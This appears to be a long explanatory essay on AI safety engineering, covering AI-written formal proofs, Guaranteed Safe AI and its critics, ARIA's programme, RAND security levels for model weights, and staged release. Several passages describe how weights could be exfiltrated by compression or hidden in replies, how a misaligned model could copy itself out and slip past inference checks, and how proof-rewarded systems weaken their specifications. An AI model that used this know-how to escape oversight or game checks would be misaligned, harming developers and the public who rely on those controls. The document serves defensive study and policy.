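Even small models can now do some of this work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, though on a different selection of 340 theorems. An organisation could run a model of this size on its own computers, which matters if the code is secret.

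When proofs take little effort to produce, it also becomes practical to verify compiled machine code, the instructions a processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that engineers then no longer have to trust the compiler, the program that produces those instructions. Moon and Varshney's method requires trusting Dafny's compiler, so it could benefit directly from this kind of verification.

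Someone still has to specify what the software should do, which is harder than examples from mathematics suggest. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. A reader can check that this is the right statement without reading the 13 million lines that prove it. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and a mistake in those lines could make the proofs misleading. EconoTimes reports that the proofs also don't cover how the secret keys are generated.

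Anthropic avoided most of this difficulty by choosing a property that nearly every program should have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs will exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. That rules out many of the flaws attackers exploit, but a program that leaked passwords could still meet the same specification.

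AI can write specifications too, but much less reliably than it writes proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% of them meant the same as the original. In another example, a model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

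Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the view that specifications still need experts, but their examples support it. So does the empty rule that passed Moon and Varshney's gates. Rewarding an AI system for finishing proofs creates an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove when the proof is hard.

The proof checker needs protection as well, since AI agents are good at finding flaws in it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers began shipping four additional checkers after agents found vulnerabilities in the existing one in 2026. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of the new checkers and proved it consistent. An engineer can run a proof through all of them and investigate if they disagree, but they would all accept a correct proof about the wrong payment rule.

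Reviewers can test a specification without reading the proof. Google DeepMind's team restored two old bugs in test versions of the Signal program and confirmed that each violated a security theorem. Someone reviewing the payment rule could likewise list a few outcomes that must never happen, such as $1,000 leaving the account in two steps, and check whether the specification forbids them.

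## Proving that a system's effects are acceptable

Guaranteed Safe AI extends formal proof from software to its effects on the outside world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and set out how such proofs might work. The proofs need a model of the world, and co-author Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is one possible way to learn that model from data.

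They begin their case for proof with the limits of testing and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check. The AI can be a neural network whose internal workings nobody understands.

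Suppose an AI decides when to charge large batteries on a local power grid. The specification might require that no cable overheats. The world model would describe how quickly cables heat up, and might give the demand from local homes as a range of 40 to 60 megawatts. The verifier would have to show that the charging plan keeps every cable from overheating at any demand in that range.

In the paper's formal definition, a specification gives each combination of AI and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the score falls within a permitted range. For a limit on the chance of harm, this amounts to:

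P(harm | π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M

Here π is the AI's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. M is the set of world models the engineers consider possible, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The limit must hold for every model in the set because the engineers may not know which one is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what risk is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation.

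They also grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models, which human experts audit in full at grade 3 | A model with a proof that it simplifies physics correctly (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
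| Specification (0 to 7) | None, human judges' impressions, or plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties (3), or logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts (4) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No guarantee, or various kinds of testing | Automated searches for failures, including some that would cover every case if they ran forever (6 and 7) | A known limit on what remains unchecked (8), a proven limit on the probability of failure (9), or such a proof that people can read (10) |

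Strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above. One system can mix grades, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. But a high grade in one part can't make up for a low grade in another. A grade 10 proof about a grade 1 simulator would show only that the simulator predicts no harm.

The paper also offers a starting definition of harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative would have led to a better one. Whoever sets the default therefore decides much of what counts as harm. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient with a wellbeing score of 0.4, when another would have given 0.7. The treatment did harm if the default is 0.5, but not if the default is set at 0.3 because most people with the disease do badly.

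### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). However intelligent a system becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Simple, reliable hardware can check a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They also argue that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AGI will very likely find the weakness.

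One proposal is to build safety checks into machines. Software would carry a proof that it meets a specification, and chips would run only software with such a proof. To stop a terrorist from spreading an engineered virus, for example, data centres would run only certified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would operate only with a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy this way will not be neural networks. AI would instead work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method converted a number-adding network into Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. Tegmark also proposes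 outlawing AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds.

A proof shows what no AI can do, but only under the proof's assumptions. The "only path" claim also depends heavily on the word "guarantees". Perhaps only proof can guarantee safety, but weaker safeguards might still be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the more modest 2024 paper, which says that Guaranteed Safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees and recommends using it alongside testing and interpretability. Their hardware scheme would also need a global standard, so a developer could not adopt all of it alone.

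### How small risks add up

A bound that sounds tiny can permit a large risk if it applies to each action separately. Suppose a verifier proves that each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the AI takes 10,000 actions a day, or one about every nine seconds. If the bound holds for each action whatever happened before it, the highest chance of at least one harm in a day is:

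1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The permitted risk grows quickly:

| Time in operation | Actions | Highest chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 26% |
| 1 year | 3.65 million | 97% |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be much lower. But to guarantee at most a 1% chance of harm over a year, the verifier would need a bound of about one in 365 million per action. To guarantee at most a one-in-a-million chance, it would need a bound of about one in 3.65 trillion.

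Proving that the AI never causes harm according to the world model does not avoid this problem, because the model may be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one error per million steps, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 3% chance of a year without a violation.

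Testing alone could hardly show that a model is accurate enough. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 years of operation without a failure. Running 300 copies for a year without a failure would also be enough, but only if conditions stayed the same afterwards. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from understanding why the model is right.

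Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. Shorter periods make the proofs easier and give engineers a chance to correct the model. But risk still accumulates, since 365 daily approvals that each permit a 1% chance of harm permit a 97% chance of harm over the year.

### Whether anyone can model people, biology or society

Critics doubt that good enough world models exist. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one biological proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

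Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says that a world model must be sound but need not be complete, meaning that every claim in it must be true but it can leave a great deal out. For example, a model can correctly include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The grid model similarly uses a range for demand rather than a forecast.

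This is a good answer to the objection about starting conditions, at least for engineered systems. Engineers don't need to know how much power each home is using, only the highest and lowest possible totals. But they do need to know that those limits are right, and in biology that knowledge is often missing.

Ammann's own example shows the difficulty. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any combination could let the virus in. She accepts that this would rule out some helpful gene therapies. The check would still require reliable predictions about a huge number of interactions, and she says that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. A virus that cannot enter human cells might still destroy crops. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore largely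 stands.

Machine learning could supply some of the missing models, but someone would need to know how large their errors are. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The simulation replaced the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. It was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified limit on its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure the error of a learned model, but it presents learning and verifying such models together as a goal for future research.

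People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them the person does. This could work for a self-driving car, which can allow for a pedestrian stepping out at any moment. It works badly for a system that gives advice, because almost no answer will pass if the list includes everything a person might do with it. Leaving out the harmful uses would let more answers pass, but the guarantee would then depend on nobody choosing those uses.

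Ammann concedes most of this. She says the method is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless there are enough people for individual differences to average out. She also does not consider it promising for chatbots. This narrows the claim, but much of the critics' point still holds, because persuasion, fraud and most misuse depend on what particular people do.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI is powerful enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then it must be possible to model the world accurately. But an attacker has to predict only one route to success, not every route that a safety proof must cover. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside a neural network, where nobody could audit it.

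### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to specify what the AI must not do. Engineers can often find a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system searching for plans that satisfy the substitute may find ones that are still harmful. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. He reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. This doesn't rule out useful verification, because the cases that arise in practice can be easier. Chip designers routinely use solvers for NP-complete problems for this reason.

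Ammann replies that a specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, such as an overheated cable. Engineers could also pair the AI with a simpler backup controller. The verifier would then only have to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still return the system to safety. If a step might leave the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it, the backup would take over before that step.

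This approach works for a power grid, because engineers know what an overheated cable is and how to reduce the load. For harm in general, it mainly narrows the claim. Someone still has to define the safe conditions that the backup returns to, and no backup can take back a leaked secret. Ammann likewise describes the approach as safety engineering and not a full solution to alignment.

She also expects AI to help write models and specifications, with people auditing the results. Dickson had predicted that AI would help more with proving than with these earlier steps, and the evidence so far supports him. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, also found that automatically translated specifications are often well formed but wrong. It describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete tasks safely.

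### Whether a proof about a model says anything about the world

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. He writes that its guarantee covered the internal design of the onboard software, but not the physical landing or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects.

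Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model. Her main protection against a wrong model is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If a heatwave pushed demand on the grid to 70 megawatts, the monitor would detect that this was outside the model's range and switch to a more cautious plan. This works well when the error becomes visible before the damage occurs and a safe fallback exists. It offers little protection against sudden, irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen.

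Ammann proposes connecting a proof to a particular machine through cryptographic checks and hardware that people can trust not to have hidden changes. This answers Dickson's question if the hardware is trustworthy, but the hardware must then be verified too.

She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar point, describing a proof's stated limits as the conditions that make the proof meaningful. Written assumptions have an advantage over test results because outsiders can dispute them, but they may still be false.

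Dickson also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann answers that a proof can instead establish an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as at most a 1% chance that a temperature exceeds 15 degrees. Weaker proofs show only that an estimate would approach the right answer with enough computing power. This fully answers the charge against the 2024 paper, which allows for all these kinds of proof, but it does little to defend Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AGI that provably never lies or escapes.

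A very capable AI might also hide something harmful inside a plan that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The AI could then only give that plan or decline to answer, which would convey at most one bit of information. The reasoning is sound, but most practical problems have many good solutions. For those, she would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice of solution could carry, which is a weaker guarantee.

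### How ARIA's programme changed direction

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other AI systems act only within proven limits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended test areas. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

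ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project that November. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant for the main award. The money went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

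ARIA then changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems and moving its main focus to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she wrote as programme director in May 2026, Ammann says the direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get a comparable AI without one.

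By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for these projects specified eight-week cycles, with independent experts trying to break each team's work, according to Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

Results from the original test domains are modest. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes, and it is now developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA does not appear to have announced any deployed AI system with a proven limit on the harm it causes in the physical world.

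ARIA stopped the second round before anyone had attempted the work, so the change of direction does not show that such proofs are impossible. But the programme best placed to answer the critics has postponed the hardest test. The revised plan still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals.

Other supporters have moved the same way. A newsletter about Guaranteed Safe AI turned explicitly to AI security in late 2025 (*Can we secure AI with formal methods*, 2025). In a comment on Dickson's essay, a collaborator of Tegmark's had predicted that AI with a PhD-level ability to prove theorems would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI now writes millions of lines of proof, but the applications have mostly been in software.

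### Where it could be used first

Security software is the closest to practical use because it needs only a small world model, which describes what an attacker can do to a computer rather than how a society works. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, built verified flight-control software for aircraft including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann's letter, expert attackers could not break it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

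Engineers already write world models by hand for machines that operate in well-understood conditions, such as aircraft controllers. Ammann cites existing uses in railways and autonomous vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a ranked set of rules, models of the situations it should handle, and monitors that check whether it is still in one of those situations. If it isn't, a backup with simpler rules takes over.

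Proofs for power grids and supply chains are further away. Engineers understand the individual parts well, but the models must also account for weather, markets and many separate operators. Ammann considers grids and supply chains a good fit for the method, and says it works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate. The 2024 paper's most ambitious example is an AI that designs geoengineering projects and proves that they will stabilise the climate, which looks very distant by that standard.

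How soon we can prove that a DNA synthesis machine is safe could depend on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early projects, while Dickson says that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. They could both be right. Engineers could try now to prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list, because that is a software problem. But proving that a sequence nobody has seen before is harmless would require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

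## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer can enforce most of the safeguards described so far only on computers it controls. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the sandbox, monitoring or shutdown controls, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

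### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
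| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data, chips that shield the weights while in use, four layers |
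| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The leading states can each mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a standard to certify against. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one forgotten copy of the weights.

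### Where the leading developers stand

Security reviews described by the Financial Times in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays the story and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It had also said that no leading developer had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic and its reviewers therefore agree that it cannot count on stopping a capable state.

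Weaker attackers are also becoming more dangerous. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI in September. Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give attackers access to its model weights, but if AI lets three people do what used to take a large team, the measures RAND thought sufficient against criminals in 2024 may no longer be enough.

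Several developers have committed in voluntary safety frameworks to match their security to what their models can do. RAND found in 2024 that these frameworks had no concrete plans for the security measures. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that governments should require it.

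### Preparing for the highest level

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded the following year, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the task force's standard, concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this does not commit either company to adopting it.

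The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights would be stored in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger air-gapped network. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that staff had tested and signed. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the data.

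Some of these protections are not yet possible. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor to protect their memory, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. Training one model across several sites might also become impractical, because staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

An air-gapped model can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues therefore have in mind a developer that has nearly automated its own AI research and so gains more from using the model internally than from selling access. A company that adopted SL5 before reaching that point would lose much of its business. *AI Security Priorities* argues that companies will underinvest in security anyway, because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It proposes that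 governments share the cost or guarantee purchases, and argues that only they have the authority and capabilities that SL5 needs.

### Limiting how much data can leave

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, moving one terabyte out takes at least 100 days. The limit applies equally whether a foreign spy is stealing the weights or the model is copying them out itself.

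Compression shortens that time. Developers already compress models up to fourfold to run them more cheaply, which would cut the 100 days to 25. A thief can compress them further because a stolen copy does not have to work well immediately. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold, then repaired it by retraining on about 0.01% as much text as it was originally trained on. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not from tests of a repaired model.

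They also give a simple formula for the thief's chance of finishing undetected, (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. Suppose p is 1%:

| Compression | Days to remove one terabyte at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37% |
| 4-fold | 25 | 78% |
| 16-fold | 6.25 | 94% |
| 100-fold | 1 | 99% |

The limit on outgoing data slows a theft, which is useful only if somebody is looking for it. A developer should also set the limit by the compressed size of the model. For the theft to still take the full 100 days if the thief compresses the model 100-fold, the developer would have to let out only 100 megabytes a day.

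That would be very restrictive for a popular service, which may send out hundreds of gigabytes daily. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning before sending out the answer.

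### Detecting a slow leak

A thief who controls the developer's servers could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this. A language model uses random numbers to choose each token, so if the developer fixes the seed that generates them, a trusted second server can rerun the request and compare the results. Small differences in hardware and software cause some innocent mismatches, and a thief could still hide a small amount of data among them.

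In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling out weights. At that rate, the estimated time to steal a one-terabyte model would rise from one day to more than 200. But compressing the weights 16-fold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks, so a developer has good reason to combine the check with a limit on outgoing data. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could hide about 50 megabytes of stolen data daily. Stealing the one-terabyte model would then take over three years even with 16-fold compression, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

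A slow leak may never look alarming on any one day. Operators should look for outbound data that customers' requests do not explain, groups of accounts that collect unusually steady amounts of output, and replies that fail the rerun too often. They also need to add these up across servers, because 10,000 servers could each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

An ordinary statistical test run on the same traffic every day will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) discusses a kind of test designed for continual checking. Brown and colleagues favour adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. Watermarking takes few resources, but it helps only after the theft.

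### Employees, contractors and the model itself

Network limits don't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but not on how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers use a model without reading its weights file makes restricting access less disruptive to their work. The SL5 draft also sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting at each level, and requires two people to authorise critical operations. Its developers are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

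Even limited access can create security risks. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They took no weights. Anthropic learned of the problem through an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

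A misaligned model with access to the developer's systems could also try to copy itself out of them. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as another insider threat and expect many of the defences against state attackers to help, but their draft includes no measures specific to it. Anthropic's August report argued that its staff would detect such an attempt and limit the harm. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this because the company had failed to notice open internet access in its own cyber tests.

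That criticism is fair, and models also write the replies, which gives them another advantage over human thieves. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their check would not catch a model whose intended behaviour included revealing its own weights, since the rerun would produce the same reply. A hardware limit on outbound data would still slow the theft.

### Copying abilities without taking the weights

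In distillation, a competitor sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of attempting to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Weight security does not prevent distillation, because the competitor uses only the answers the developer sells. A limit on outgoing data barely helps either, since even a large collection of text answers is tiny compared with the weights.

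Developers can limit requests per account and look for accounts that work together, but questions from someone trying to copy the model may look much like a customer's. According to Brown and colleagues, models distilled from another model's answers typically perform much worse than the original, so stealing the weights is still worth more than distilling the model.

Research ideas are harder to protect than a model's weights or answers. A later RAND report extends the five security levels to the techniques behind AI progress, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival who learned them would still need the chips and data to train a comparable model, but monitoring how much data leaves the network would not reveal the theft.

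### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so those weights don't need protection from theft. Supporters argue that publishing weights allows independent study, helps more people defend themselves and prevents a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses an open letter on the importance of open-weight models.

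The argument about independent study is strong, because most of the filtering and unlearning experiments described earlier involved retraining a model, which outsiders can do only with its weights.

Open models could help or hurt defence. In a draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) considers open models from trusted developers critical, because people might otherwise run models that untrusted developers had trained to behave maliciously. But ekr also says that AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may do so for some time. If so, giving both sides the same new model could make things worse at first.

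The main objection to publishing model weights is that they cannot be recalled if someone later discovers a dangerous use. Tamper-resistant training makes abuse harder but has not prevented it.

Opponents of secrecy can reply that it protects little if open models are nearly as capable. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers think smaller open models may already do much of what Mythos can. That would weaken the case for guarding Mythos, but only if those models can also turn the flaws they find into working attacks.

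The case for publishing model weights is strongest when comparable abilities are already public, and weakest for the first model with a dangerous new ability. A developer that is unsure can keep the weights private and publish them later, but it cannot make published weights private again. However, waiting leaves power with the developer in the meantime, and outsiders have to trust its account of the model.

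### Letting outsiders study guarded weights

Security can make that account harder to check. The SL5 draft confines interpretability research to the Weight Enclaves, so an outside researcher would need permission to enter the facility or a way to run approved code there. Even the developer's own researchers would have to get their code tested and signed, which would slow down anyone who changes an experiment several times a day.

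Limits on outbound data also make it harder for researchers to study a model's internals. If a researcher records 10,000 numbers per token from each of a model's 100 layers, at two bytes per number, each token produces 2 megabytes of data. Five texts of 1,000 tokens each would use up a daily limit of 10 gigabytes. The recordings could also help a thief reconstruct some of the weights.

One way to reconcile the two is to run outside researchers' experiments inside a secure enclave that holds the weights. A researcher would submit code, a reviewer would check it, the enclave would run it, and only a small summary would leave. The SL5 draft describes most of the necessary parts, including controlled ways to send in code and combine results before export. RAND similarly recommends developing secure hardware that holds the weights and allows only certain machine-learning operations. Researchers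 could develop their methods on open models first and use the enclave for the final experiments.

This would protect the weights much better than handing out copies, but the reviewer could also block an embarrassing experiment or withhold its result. The developer would be a poor reviewer, for the same reason that critics objected to OpenAI choosing who investigated its escaped agents. A government institute or another independent body could approve experiments instead, and the developer could object only on security grounds. The developer would have to trust that body's staff with some of its secrets, and they would need the same vetting as the developer's own employees.

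## Releasing a model in stages while defences are strengthened

A developer that has secured a model's weights still has to decide who may use the model. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group, usually people who defend likely targets, and lets in more users later. Most experience with staged release so far comes from cybersecurity, where the same model can help people repair flaws or exploit them.

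### Buying time before others catch up

A developer can't keep a new ability rare for long by restricting its own model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Restriction therefore gives defenders a limited time to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. That time ends when any developer releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards, but not when another developer builds one and restricts it too.

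A few months is a short time for software repair. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in 120 days, and the restricted model finds a flaw on day 10. If 60 days pass before a person checks it, the patch arrives on about day 84, and users have five weeks to install it. If 110 days pass, the patch arrives two weeks after attackers get their model, and even an instant patch would leave users no time to install it before then.

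### Conditions for each step

A staged release has five steps, and the developer needs a condition for moving from each one to the next:

1. Test the model before outsiders use it. Testers should switch off its safeguards, because they need to know what an attacker could do with it. If it adds nothing dangerous to what people can already get, the other stages are unnecessary.
2. Give access to vetted defenders. The best candidates maintain software that many others depend on. The developer should first make sure that it can see how they use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it.
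3. Fix what they find. The developer should count the patches that users have installed, since a long list of known flaws protects nobody.
4. Widen access to more defenders. If unrepaired flaws are piling up, the new members should include people who can write patches.
5. Release the model generally. This requires either safeguards that experts have tried hard to bypass, or enough repairs that the model no longer gives attackers much help.

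Developers should ideally write down the condition for the last stage before the first begins, when there is less commercial pressure to relax it. In May 2026, Anthropic said it would release models of the Mythos class once it had developed far stronger safeguards, but it named no test that those safeguards had to pass. The condition also didn't depend on how many flaws anyone had repaired, which is odd because repair was the reason for the restricted period. Anthropic could reply that unrepaired flaws matter less if the safeguards stop attackers from using the model, but the public would then depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

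### Limited access to Mythos

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The programme had about 50 partners by May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

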